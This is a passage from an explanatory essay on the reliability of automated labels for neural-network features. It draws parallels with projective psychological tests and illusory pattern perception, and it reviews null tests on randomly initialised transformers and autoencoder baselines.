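Clinicians need norms, the results of ordinary people, to judge whether an answer is unusual. In the 1970s the psychologist John Exner gave the Rorschach a set of norms and detailed rules, called the Comprehensive System. But in a 1999 study of 123 volunteers at a Californian blood bank, one in six had scores that supposedly indicated schizophrenia. Clinicians usually interpreted the TAT without norms, and only 3 percent of nearly 100 psychologists working in juvenile and family courts used a standard scoring system for it.

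Rorschach scorers rate more than 100 variables, and they often disagree with each other on many of the ones clinicians rely on most. Scorers of drawing tests agree well in some studies and poorly in others.

Lilienfeld and colleagues found support for the validity of a small number of Rorschach and TAT scores, but not for the large majority. The Rorschach did fairly well at identifying schizophrenia and other conditions that involve disordered thinking, but it did not consistently detect depression or anxiety disorders. The evidence for figure drawings was weaker still, and Scientific American reports no strong evidence for interpreting individual signs in them. People who draw badly have somewhat higher rates of psychological disorder as a group, but clinicians also tend to see mental illness in healthy people who can't draw.

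Even a valid score may add little to what a clinician already knows from an interview or a questionnaire. Lilienfeld told Emory University that adding the Rorschach to other information may make clinicians' predictions worse.

Many validity studies also compare equal numbers of people with and without a condition. Lilienfeld and colleagues warn that this makes a test look more useful than it is, since most conditions that clinicians look for affect far fewer than half of people. Detection scores for labels have the same weakness when the feature is active in half of the passages.

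Defenders of the tests say that critics overemphasize the negative findings, and that a skilled clinician can use the tests to learn what patients don't reveal about themselves. Some also argue that fixed scoring keeps clinicians' own projections out of the results. *Attachment Style and Internet Addiction*, which reports a survey that used the Rorschach, calls the test "immune" to bias because examiners code the answers by set criteria and interpret them from the manual.

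Fixed criteria limit what an individual examiner can add, but they can't correct a mistake in the manual. Some psychologists interpret seeing things in the white spaces of a blot as a sign of a negative, contrary streak. If whoever first proposed this was influenced by the idea of "negative space", every examiner who follows the rule repeats the error.

A better defence is that the Chapmans tested the wrong part of the Rorschach, because their signs were about what people saw in the blots. Damion Searls, who has written a history of the test, says in *The Rorschach Test Is More Accurate Than You Think* (Strochlic, 2017) that it is about "how you see, not what you see". A score for disordered thinking depends on how someone arrives at an answer and doesn't require a symbolic link such as the one between eyes and suspicion. This may be why such scores have held up better. In 2013 Joni Mihura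 and colleagues also found support for some Rorschach variables, and critics replied. The case against intuitive readings of signs is much stronger than the case against Rorschach scores as a whole.

### Descriptions that fit everyone

A reading can also seem accurate because it would suit almost anybody. In a classroom study published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and later handed them all the same text, much of it from an astrology book, as if it were each student's individual result. On average, they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5. Psychologists call this the Forer effect or the Barnum effect.

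The text did fit the students, but they were wrong to take the fit as evidence that the test had worked, because they didn't know how well the text would fit other people. We learn almost nothing about a person from a statement that is true of 95 percent of people, but a good deal from one that is true of 5 percent.

The Forer effect misleads clinicians because a patient who hears a vague reading and says "that's me" seems to have confirmed it. Features give no such feedback, but a researcher who reads a broad label next to a feature's top-activating examples may be in much the same position as Forer's students. The label describes those passages, but it might describe the passages for many other features just as well.

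### What carries over to labels

Agreement among experts can be weak evidence that they are right, as handwriting analysis shows. King and Koehler cite a 1992 review by Dean, in which graphologists' interpretations of the same samples correlated at 0.42 on average. For untrained people, the figure was 0.30. The correlation between handwriting and actual personality was about 0.12 on a generous estimate.

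A simple model makes the gap easier to understand. Suppose each reading is a mixture of the truth, an association that all the readers share, and random error that differs from reader to reader:

reading = *a* × truth + *b* × shared association + error

If the truth and the association are unrelated and all the quantities are standardized, a reading correlates with the truth at *a* and with the association at *b*, and two readers correlate with each other at *a*² + *b*². With *a* = 0.12 and an agreement of 0.42, the truth contributes 0.12², or about 0.014. The shared association contributes the other 0.406, or 97 percent of the agreement. These figures come from a mixture of studies, so this is only an illustration. Adding more readers would not remove the association's influence, since they would all share it.

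The same is true of explainer models that share tendencies. Their agreement rules out some random errors, but it can't distinguish *a* from *b*.

The comparison is less exact in other ways. King and Koehler's students had to rely on memory, while an explainer has every passage in its prompt when it writes the label. The students also answered questions about particular pairs, whereas an explainer has to come up with the pattern itself, which gives familiar ideas another way to influence the label. And because the students saw cases with and without each feature of handwriting, they had the whole four-fold table, even if they made poor use of it, while an explainer often gets only half.

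The biggest difference is that claims about features are easier to check than claims about patients. A psychologist who wants to test whether a patient is suspicious needs interviews, other tests or a long period of observation, and all of these can be wrong. A researcher can test whether a feature responds to "sta" by running the subject model on sentences that contain "stapler" and "antenna". This takes seconds, and the same text gives the same activations every time. The researcher can then test thousands more sentences, including ones where the explainer's explanation would predict the wrong activations.

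Clinicians had evidence against the Draw-a-Person signs years before the Chapmans' study, but many kept using them because the signs still seemed to show up in their patients. Easy tests of feature labels will likewise help only if researchers run them on the labels they already find convincing.

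## What people and AI models see in random data

A clinician who links large eyes in a drawing to suspicion may sometimes be right, because the patient may really be suspicious. Pure noise removes this possibility. If people report seeing a letter in an image of computer-generated random dots, they supplied the letter themselves, apart from any slight chance resemblance in the dots.

### A letter averaged out of noise

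Gosselin and Schyns (2003), in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, had people look for the letter S in white noise, in which each pixel is randomly black or white. No image contained an S, but the observers firmly believed that they had seen one. Three people completed 20,000 yes-or-no trials over two weeks, according to Compton, Roop and colleagues (2022), in *Stimulus whitening improves the efficiency of reverse correlation*.

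The researchers then worked backwards from the answers to the letter each person had in mind. Psychologists call this reverse correlation, and the simplest version takes four steps:

1. Write each image as a row of numbers, with 1 for a dark pixel and −1 for a light one.
2. Keep the row as it is if the observer said yes, and reverse all its signs if the observer said no.
3. Add up the rows, one pixel position at a time, and divide by a constant.
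4. Draw the totals as a picture, with the highest totals darkest.

In symbols, this is

*β̂* = (1/*p*) *X*ᵀ*y*

where *X* has one row per image and one column per pixel, *y* lists the answers as 1 or −1, and *p* is the number of pixels. The result, *β̂*, is an estimate of the observer's internal picture of an S. The method assumes that people say yes when an image matches that picture well enough.

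Suppose an observer accepts 10,000 images and rejects 10,000. A pixel on the curve of the S might be dark in 51 percent of the accepted images and 49 percent of the rejected ones. Nobody would notice this in a single image, but chance would typically produce a difference of only 0.7 points, so a two-point gap stands out. With 100 images of each kind, chance differences would be around 7 points and would hide the letter, which is why the experiments are so long. In a later version with faces, described in Discover, five volunteers each judged more than 10,000 random grids, spending about a second on each.

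If the observers had answered at random, the accepted and rejected images would have had nearly the same average, and the picture would have been speckled grey. An S can appear only if people said yes more often to images that happened to look a little like one. A second experiment recovered a smile in the same way.

The picture shows what people were looking for, but not whether they saw it. Someone who saw only dots and picked the patterns closest to an S would produce the same result. The evidence that people believed they saw an S comes from what they said.

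The researchers' expectations can influence the picture too. Gosselin and Schyns smoothed their raw estimates, which assumes that fine detail is irrelevant. Others add noise to a photograph of a neutral face, so they can only find departures from that face. Compton and colleagues warn that such assumptions directly affect the estimate and will bias it if they are wrong.

### The same noise with different expectations

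In *Faces in the mist*, Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011) tested 699 students with 480 images of randomly placed dark blobs. Some students looked for faces and others for letters. They practised on images that contained real faces or letters. These became fainter until, without the students knowing, only noise remained.

Students reported seeing faces in 32 percent of the noise images and letters in 36 percent. Afterwards, the vast majority said they were convinced that some of the images had contained what they were looking for. A few guessed that the images were only noise and never reported seeing anything.

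Both groups saw the same images, but the averages differed. Illusory letters depended on dark patches near the centre, while illusory faces depended on patches scattered across the image, with more on the left. When the researchers added an oval outline to every image, the average for faces showed eyes, a nose and a mouth. These averages exclude 11 to 25 percent of each group, who did badly on the easy practice images or reported fewer than five faces or letters in the noise.

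In a 2014 study by Jiangang Liu and colleagues, participants looked for faces in images of noise, then returned a week later to look for letters in the same images, National Geographic reports. Each time, the researchers told them that half the images contained what they were looking for. Participants reported faces in 34 percent of the images and letters in 38 percent. Subtracting the average image in which they reported no face from the average image in which they reported one left a crude face shape.

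Liu and colleagues also scanned participants' brains. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Closer Look at the Face in Your Toast*, the right fusiform face area, which responds strongly to real faces, was more active when participants reported an illusory one. This suggests that they weren't just pressing a button to please the experimenter. However, Rieth and colleagues point out that this area also becomes active when people merely imagine or anticipate a face, so the scans don't establish what participants saw.

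### A disputed motive

Whitson and Galinsky (2008), in *Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception*, found that people who lacked control were more likely to see images in noise, false correlations in stock market information, and conspiracies. The effect was weaker when people first affirmed their sense of self, which Whitson and Galinsky took as a sign that people see these patterns because they need structure.

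Later results are less convincing. *Lacking Control*, a 2011 article with two experiments, found the effect only in negative situations. In positive situations, people without control saw many fewer images than people with full control. Van Elk and Lodder ran seven experiments for *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (2018) and found no effect. They also reanalysed earlier studies and found strong evidence of publication bias, meaning that positive results had been more likely to be published. Their own experiments measured things like magical thinking and conspiracy beliefs, so they didn't directly retest whether people see images in noise. Still, the claim that people see patterns because they feel helpless now looks weak, though the findings on illusory letters and faces don't depend on it.

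### Poor discrimination or readiness to say yes

Someone who reports a face in noise may be bad at telling faces from noise, or may be good at it but quick to say yes. Signal detection theory separates the two by mixing trials that contain a face with trials that don't. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of real faces that the observer reports. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of noise images in which the observer reports a face anyway. Two formulas then give discrimination, *d′*, and the strictness of the observer's threshold, *c*:

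*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)  and  *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A *d′* of zero means that the observer can't tell faces from noise. A negative *c* means a lenient threshold and a positive one means a strict threshold. Here are three invented observers:

| Observer | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
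|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able and lenient | 90% | 34% | 1.69 | −0.43 |
| Barely able | 40% | 34% | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Able and strict | 66% | 10% | 1.69 | 0.43 |

The first two observers have the same rate of false alarms for different reasons. The third is as good at the task as the first but needs more evidence before reporting a face, so it misses more real faces. An experiment that uses only noise measures only false alarms, so the first two observers look identical in it.

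The instructions probably made people more willing to report a face. Rieth and colleagues told students to report one about half the time, and said they might be quite accurate even if they felt they were guessing. The students still reported faces less than half the time.

Experiments that include real targets suggest that both factors matter. *You Don't See What I See* found that people with certain personality traits tended to be less sensitive to targets in noisy images and to have more false alarms. It attributes this to some people having noisier visual systems, in which random activity is more often mistaken for a signal. *Anomalous visual experience is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness*, by contrast, ruled out both sensitivity and response bias as explanations for its results, and asked whether some people are better at detecting face-like patterns that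 occur in the noise by chance.

For an explainer, a hit would be naming a pattern when the feature has one, and a false alarm would be naming one when it doesn't. An explainer that names patterns too readily might improve if researchers allowed it to answer "no pattern", but one that can't tell which features have a pattern needs better evidence.

### Number series without a rule

Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, tested language models on 724 series of whole numbers. Some series followed a simple rule, such as adding the same number each time. Others followed a rule except for one number that was off by one, and 200 were random. A hundred of the random series could go up or down, like 54, 1, 78, 7, 49, and the other hundred only increased.

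Five models saw the first five numbers of each series and had to "explain the regularity" in one sentence. This wording presupposes that there is one, as many explainer prompts do. In a second version, the prompt added that the model could call the series random if it found no significant regularity. The table gives the percentage of random series that each model called random:

| Model | Any order, first prompt | Any order, "random" allowed | Rising, first prompt | Rising, "random" allowed |
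|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 83 | 1 | 38 |
| o3 | 28 | 87 | 9 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 14 | 93 | 6 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0 | 86 | 0 | 17 |
| Average | 12.8 | 75.8 | 4.8 | 36.4 |

The evaluator, which was o3 itself, accepted either "random" or any rule that fitted the series, because any five numbers fit some rule. A fourth-degree polynomial, for example, can always be made to pass through them. With the first prompt, about 14 percent of the answers about the unordered series and about 31 percent of those about the rising series gave a rule that fitted. False descriptions of the numbers made up 73 percent of the answers for the unordered series and 65 percent for the rising series. Some answers from o3 and o4-mini appealed to atomic numbers, football players, tarot or telephone country codes, none of which fitted the series.

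Most of these false patterns seem to come from the models' readiness to report a pattern. When the prompt allowed the answer "random", the models named far fewer false patterns but still gave a correct rule for every series with a constant difference and nearly every one with a constant ratio. Models that couldn't tell random series from simple patterns would not have done both.

The stricter threshold led the models to dismiss some imperfect patterns as random. In one group of series, the gaps between numbers grew by a fixed amount, except that one number was wrong. With the second prompt, o4-mini called 59 percent of these series random, and o3 called 33 percent random. Ishikawa and colleagues counted these answers as successes because the series had no exact rule. In labelling, many would be misses, because a feature can follow a real pattern with a few exceptions.

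Permission helped much less with the rising series. A model may have kept searching for a rule because it could already say something true but trivial, such as that the numbers increase. Permission hardly helped Gemini. It called more of the unordered series random than before, but it also stopped finding other rules that fitted, so its overall success on them fell from 31 to 30 percent.

Ishikawa and colleagues suggest that models are under implicit pressure to answer whatever the prompt asks. As evidence that models may assert rules they could recognise as wrong, they point out that o3, acting as evaluator, accepted only 52 of its own 100 answers about the unordered series. This evidence is weakened by the evaluation prompt, which disclosed how each series had been made and so gave o3 information it had lacked when it wrote the answers.

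All five models date from April 2025 or earlier and their developers have since replaced them, so the percentages are a poor guide to current explainers. But the effect of adding one sentence to the prompt is a good reason to check a prompt's wording before blaming the model.

### Groups, companies and coincidences

Mai and colleagues compared nine language models with people on three tasks adapted from work like Whitson and Galinsky's. The later doubts about Whitson and Galinsky's work concern the effect of losing control, so the tasks can still be useful.

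In the first task, the reader chooses a teammate from one of two groups of animals after reading reports about their members, such as one about a squirrel who shared his winter nuts. The larger group has 18 good reports and 8 bad ones. The smaller has 9 good and 4 bad, which is the same ratio. In the second task, the reader chooses between two companies. One has 16 good reports and 8 bad ones, and the other has 8 good and 4 bad.

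The third task asks whether two events are connected. In one story, emails between the reader's boss and a coworker suddenly increase the day before the reader is refused a promotion. Ratings run from 1 to 7, where 4 means "uncertain". About 100 people took part in each task, and each model answered about 100 times.

| | Chose the smaller group | Chose the smaller company | Rated connection |
|---|---|---|---|
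| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 6% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% | 5.89 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
| Llama 8B | 17% | 48% | 5.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 28% | 37% | 4.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 66% | 5.12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32% | 30% | 4.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17% | 23% | 6.46 |
| Average of models | 15% | 31% | 5.37 |

On average, the models were further than people from the neutral answer on every task. There were exceptions, and Gemma even preferred the smaller company. OpenAI's newer models weren't consistently better than its older ones. GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025 and has also been superseded, came close to an even split on the companies but gave coincidences the highest ratings of the four.

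The first two columns exaggerate the difference between models and people. A hundred answers from one model are more like a hundred answers from one person than one answer each from a hundred people. A model with only a slight preference for the larger group can choose it nearly every time, while people are more likely to split because they differ from each other.

A preference for the larger group may also be sensible. Suppose a reader starts by treating every proportion of good behaviour as equally likely. The best estimate after reading is then (good reports + 1) / (all reports + 2), which is 67.9 percent (19/28) for the larger group and 66.7 percent (10/15) for the smaller. The larger group's estimate is higher because more reports have moved it further from the initial 50 percent. A reader who has to pick one group should therefore pick the larger, so an even split isn't obviously the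 right baseline.

Mai and colleagues ran further tests with four of the models. When both groups had equally many reports, most of the preference disappeared, so the amount of information did cause it. They then made the larger group slightly worse, giving it 16 good reports and 8 bad ones, while the smaller group had 9 good and 4 bad. The models still chose the smaller group only 22 to 35 percent of the time.

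This may not be a mistake, because the larger group was worse by less than three percentage points. With the estimate above, a reader should now choose the smaller group, by 66.7 percent to 65.4. A more cautious reader, who started as if each group already had five good and five bad reports, would choose the larger, by 61.8 percent to 60.9. The same is true of the matching test with companies. A larger group with 13 good and 13 bad reports would have been a better test, because no amount of this caution could make that group the better choice.

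Stronger evidence against caution as the explanation comes from a test in which Mai and colleagues told three of the smaller models to compare only proportions. They explained that the total number of reports was irrelevant and worked through an example, which removed any reason for caution about thin evidence. DeepSeek's choices became even, but Llama still chose the smaller group only 25 percent of the time and Gemma 24 percent. The two models may have miscounted or relied on a general impression. Mai and colleagues classed 48 percent of Llama's explanations for its choices in the original task, and 42 percent of Gemma's, as impressions formed without systematic counting.

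Caution is a weaker explanation for the results of the coincidence task, because a cautious reader would give ratings near 4. When the promotion decision came before the emails, the same four models gave average ratings between 2.5 and 2.7. When records showed that the coworker had influenced the decision, the averages rose to between 6.6 and 7. The models distinguished strong evidence from weak but were lenient when it was ambiguous, much like the first observer in the signal detection table.

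The correct answer to the original stories may not be 4, because a sudden exchange of emails is some evidence of a connection. People also rated the stories above 4, so the gap between people and models is more informative than the distance from 4. Asking the models to think step by step reduced the gap in ratings from about 24 percent of the human rating to 11 percent, and the gap in choosing the smaller group from 31 percentage points to 20.

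### Medicines that make no difference

In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 scenarios, each listing 20 to 100 patients and stating whether each patient had taken a medicine and whether they had recovered. Treated and untreated patients recovered at the same rate in every scenario, so the medicine made no difference. The models saw all four combinations of treatment and outcome, while an explainer often sees only two.

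The model had to act as a hospital doctor and rate how effective the medicine was, from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective). The average rating was 75.7 for GPT-4o mini, 40.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33.1 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o mini never answered 0, while Claude did so 4.6 percent of the time and Gemini 20.5 percent.

Some scenarios used invented names, such as Glimber medicine for Drizzlemorn disorder, and the models rated these no lower, so knowledge about real medicines can't explain this result. The models could still have relied on a general expectation that medicines work, which would be projection from a broader belief.

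But the rating scale may exaggerate the effect. Zero is the lowest possible rating, so any doubt or inconsistency can only raise the average. A model might also choose 50 to mean "I can't tell", although the prompt defined it as "quite effective". Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid extreme ratings, and they had no human participants for comparison.

Carro and colleagues also included no medicines that worked, so their results don't show whether the models would have rated those higher. In an experiment with people, Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe avoided this problem by mixing events that the participants had caused with events that they hadn't. Participants answered "I did it" or "I didn't do it", and were right in about 80 percent of trials. The same design would show whether a model that overrates useless medicines can still tell them from useful ones. Carro and colleagues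 also didn't tell the three models they tested to reason step by step, an instruction that helped in the coincidence task. Newer models have since replaced all three.

### How near these tasks come to labelling

None of these experiments asked a model to label a feature, and an explainer could do better or worse at that task. Its passages are full of real topics that it could mistake for the pattern, whereas o3 saw only five numbers and had to bring in tarot cards from outside the data. But an explainer may have forty passages to work from, and a coincidence is less likely to hold across all of them.

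Mai and colleagues labeled features only to explain their results. They recorded which features of three open models changed when they added instructions about proportions or uncertainty. GPT-4o suggested a category for each feature after seeing the words that activated it and a description of the task. Two experts, who could see GPT-4o's suggestions, then chose categories and agreed on 84.2 percent of the features.

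The experts worked independently, but they had the same suggestions and knew the purpose of the study, so they may have agreed partly because they expected the same things. They could leave a feature uncategorised, but many of the available categories came from the tasks, such as "positive behaviors" for the animals and "positive indicators" for the companies. A labeller could have put a feature that responds to any kind of praise in either category, depending on which task they had in mind.

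## Labels for networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has not learned any concepts. If an explainer's labels for its features are as good as those for a trained network's features, then good labels are not evidence that the trained network learned the concepts they mention. This comparison is a null test, in which researchers run their whole method on a system that they know lacks what they are looking for.

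In a well-known null test from 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis at the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some matched by chance.

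*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many methods for explaining neural networks fail in a similar way, because they also give plausible explanations of random networks. Correcting for the number of comparisons would have removed the salmon study's false result, but it often won't help here, because a method can do far better than chance on a random network and at least as well as it does on a trained one.

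### Five versions of the same network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a null test on labels. The paper first appeared in January 2025 with a bolder title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. It uses Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Heap and colleagues compared five versions of each model:

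- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Step 0:** the model's actual starting weights, before any training.
- **All weights random:** every weight matrix replaced with random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
- **Random except embeddings:** the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that first represent each token) left in place.
- **Control:** the trained model, but with fresh random noise in place of the embedding every time a token occurs, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

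They trained sparse autoencoders on each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and did the scoring in the fuzzing test. The score here is the probability that the scorer ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so chance is again 0.5.

In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in small models such as the 70-million-parameter one, where the random versions scored relatively low. Heap and colleagues also point out that a 2023 study of one-layer networks had found that label scores separated trained networks from random ones quite well.

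They published the labels and scores of 16 randomly chosen features from each version of the largest model, two from every fourth layer. The averages are as follows:

| Version | Average score | Lowest and highest | Token spread, layers 0–12 | Token spread, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.63–0.99 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Step 0 | 0.84 | 0.65–0.97 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| All weights random | 0.87 | 0.57–0.98 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
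| Random except embeddings | 0.87 | 0.62–1.00 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Control | 0.49 | 0.39–0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Token spread measures how widely a feature's activity is distributed across different tokens in its top-activating examples. It is 0 if all the activity is on one token. With only 16 features per version, differences of 0.02 in the average score are not meaningful.

Token spread separates the trained model from the random ones in the later layers. In the random models, features at every depth mostly respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained model, features in later layers respond to more varied tokens, and some of these features still get high scores. Heap and colleagues found this combination of wide spread and a high score only in the trained model. They take it as a rough sign of more abstract features but note that it doesn't measure abstractness directly.

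One of these features, from layer 20, scored 0.90 with the label "Initial or partial segments of personal names, specifically surnames". All five of its published examples involve actresses, such as Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman. The label scored well even though it may leave out something the trained model learned about actresses.

### Why a random network has features to label

Many of the labels for random networks are correct. In a network whose weights were all random, one feature responded only to the word "vegetables". Its label named the word, mentioned food and health, and scored 0.96. The label for an ampersand feature scored 1.00, and the label for a dollar sign feature scored 0.94.

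These features exist because a random network still passes on much of the structure of its input. Each word is rare in ordinary text, and a random network represents it with the same vector every time it occurs. Heap and colleagues give a simple model of this. Suppose the input *x* is a mixture of a few active items from a long list *z*, such as the words present, plus a little noise:

*x* = *Dz* + noise

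Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z* + *W* × noise

The second equation has the same form as the first. The directions have changed, but the same few items are still active, so a sparse autoencoder may be able to find them. In the control, a word has no fixed vector, so there are no such items to find, and the labels fail.

A real network also has non-linear steps, which this model leaves out. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data and word vectors through a small random network, and the results suggested that random networks may even make their input look sparser. The researchers leave open how much of the effect comes from preserving structure and how much from adding it.

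This account would also explain why chess gives a different result. In earlier work that Heap and colleagues cite, autoencoders found considerably better features in trained chess models than in random ones. Individual words already carry a good deal of meaning, but a chess concept such as a knight fork depends on the relative positions of several pieces, and there is no reason to expect a random network to pick out that relationship.

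### Measures that start from a known concept

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with more measures in *SAEBench*, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. They trained one set of autoencoders on layer 10 of the trained Pythia 1B and another on the same layer with its starting weights. GPT-4o mini labelled the features and then predicted which passages would activate them.

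The trained model's labels scored only slightly higher. The test may have left little room for a difference, because it used 10 randomly chosen passages and 4 active ones for each feature. A scorer that always answered no would be right 71 percent of the time if none of the random passages were active. Karvonen and colleagues also used detection rather than fuzzing, which they suggest may partly explain why their results differ from those of Heap and colleagues.

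Tests based on concepts chosen in advance showed a much larger difference between the trained and random models. In sparse probing, researchers take a concept such as a profession or a programming language, find the feature that tracks it best, and measure how well that feature alone identifies it. Another test starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse gender with profession because all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. Researchers switch off the features most related to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. The trained model did far better on both tests. Features from the random model did about as well as the model's raw activations, or worse.

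The one exception was a third test, which checks whether switching off the features for one category harms only the classifier for that category. The random model scored higher on this test, but Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into the result, because classifiers built on the random model were less accurate to begin with. They designed their tests to compare autoencoders trained on the same model, so the other differences also call for some caution.

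Classifiers that used all the raw activations reached 94 percent accuracy on the trained model and 84 percent on the random one, so most of the information needed for classification was already in the input words.

Label scores such as fuzzing and detection miss the difference because they measure how well a label fits a feature, whatever that feature is. A feature for the ampersand can get a perfect score. Sparse probing instead measures whether the autoencoder has any feature for a concept that people care about.

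*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports a similar split for CLIP, the model that matches pictures with phrases. Scores on the paper's own measures, which compare features with concepts that people have marked in images, fell sharply when an untrained autoencoder or random activations replaced the trained autoencoders. An existing measure called CKNNA gave the untrained autoencoder a higher score than the trained ones. The paper promotes the measures that passed, but sparse probing independently supports the general idea.

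### How large a difference counts

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. Researchers choose a measure of how good an explanation is, such as the average score of the labels. They compute it for the trained network and for *B* randomised copies. If *k* of the copies do at least as well as the trained network, then

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

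A small *p* means that random networks rarely do so well. With 20 copies, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With one copy it is 0.5, so comparison with a single random network can't establish a difference, however large the gap.

The paper tries the test on simple classifiers rather than labels. In one experiment, the classifiers used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. At every layer, they did much better than guessing but not significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 random versions of BERT. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test.

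The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, since much of it comes with the words themselves and survives random processing. The test measures what training has added, so a trained network can fail it while containing everything the classifier needs.

Applying the test to labels would take more computing time, because each random copy needs its own autoencoder. Heap and colleagues used one graphics processor for about 70 hours on each version of their largest model, so 20 copies would take around 1,400 hours. The test also depends on how the copies are randomized. Keeping the trained embeddings, for example, shows what the later layers have added to them.

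### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Another baseline keeps the trained network but uses random features. In 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues found that labels for autoencoder features scored higher than labels for random directions in the same activations. This showed that autoencoders found better directions than chance would.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) used a stronger baseline, in which part of the autoencoder is random and the rest can learn. The study worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and compared three kinds of restricted autoencoder. The first has a frozen decoder, so every feature keeps a random direction. The second keeps the decoder's directions close to their random starting points. The third has a frozen encoder, so chance largely determines which inputs activate each feature, and training adjusts only the activation threshold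 and the decoder.

The reported label score is 0.87 for these baselines and 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. The sparse probing scores are 0.69 and 0.72, respectively. The label scores come from single runs, so the true gap between them could be larger or smaller than 0.03.

The restricted autoencoders are less random than they sound. With a frozen decoder, the encoder still learns when each feature should be active, which is what a label describes. In the second kind, each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This leaves a lot of freedom, because a direction can meet the limit and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to its starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). The frozen encoder is the most informative of the three about labels, although even a random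 encoder receives activations that a trained network has already organised.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, mostly the most common ones. Those three designs still accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well using features other than those that generated the data, and an explainer's labels for those features might be accurate but provide little information about the network.

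### Signs of projection in the labels

A random network can have a feature that responds to the word "vegetables", and "vegetables" is the right label for it, so equal scores for trained and random networks don't show that the explainer projected anything. Individual labels are more revealing. If the embeddings are random too, the network starts with no information about which words have related meanings, so "carrot" is no closer to "vegetables" than "parliament" is. When a label for a feature in such a network describes a general idea, the idea probably came from the explainer.

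One feature from a network whose weights were all random had the label "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Its three published examples are about Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark from the Marvel films. They share the token "Stark" and have nothing obvious to do with authority.

In the network that kept its trained embeddings, a feature responded almost entirely to one token, "hand". Three of its five published examples contain "on the other hand", but the label described "physical body parts or objects held in the hand", often with a person directly involved. The label scored 0.92. The scorer could easily connect a marked "hand" with body parts, so the label helped it find the right token even though it misdescribed what the feature does.

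These cases are suggestive, but the explainer may have been given passages that were not published. Another label, "Polite expressions of gratitude", scored 0.95, yet its published examples mark the letters "cou" in words such as "couple". A label so unrelated to its feature should not have scored that well, so the published examples probably omit part of what the feature responded to. The published examples for "Stark" may also be incomplete.

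A test using passages that share no pattern would give stronger evidence of projection. Researchers could take one marked passage from each of forty unrelated features and show them to the explainer as if they all came from one feature. If the explainer gave a confident, specific label, it must have projected that label, unless the passages happened to resemble each other.

The control in Heap and colleagues' experiment comes close to a network that has learned nothing. Its 16 published labels are mostly vague lists of word types, such as "Articles, prepositions, common words, and punctuation marks", and none names a topic. One includes the phrase "no specific part of speech or grammatical function standing out". Anyone who checked the scores, which range from 0.39 to 0.57, would see reason to doubt the labels. In this small sample, the explainer responded to noise with labels that would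 fit almost anything, and did not invent specific concepts.

The control's features may not be pure noise. For three of them, every published example begins with the marker that opens a new text, so these features may respond to position, which the labels don't mention. The labelling code was based on a pipeline whose standard prompt requires an interpretation. If Heap and colleagues kept that requirement, the explainer may have written vague labels because it found nothing and couldn't leave the answer blank.

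## What changes when the texts or images change

Every label depends on a probe dataset. Researchers can see how much by labeling the same feature again with a different collection of texts or images.

If the new label differs, the explainer may have projected a concept that suits the material because the examples left the pattern unclear. But the feature may also respond to different things in different kinds of text, so that each label is right about its own dataset. Or the examples may differ by chance, as two samples from the same dataset might. Few experiments can separate projection from the other two causes.

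### A BERT neuron with several meanings

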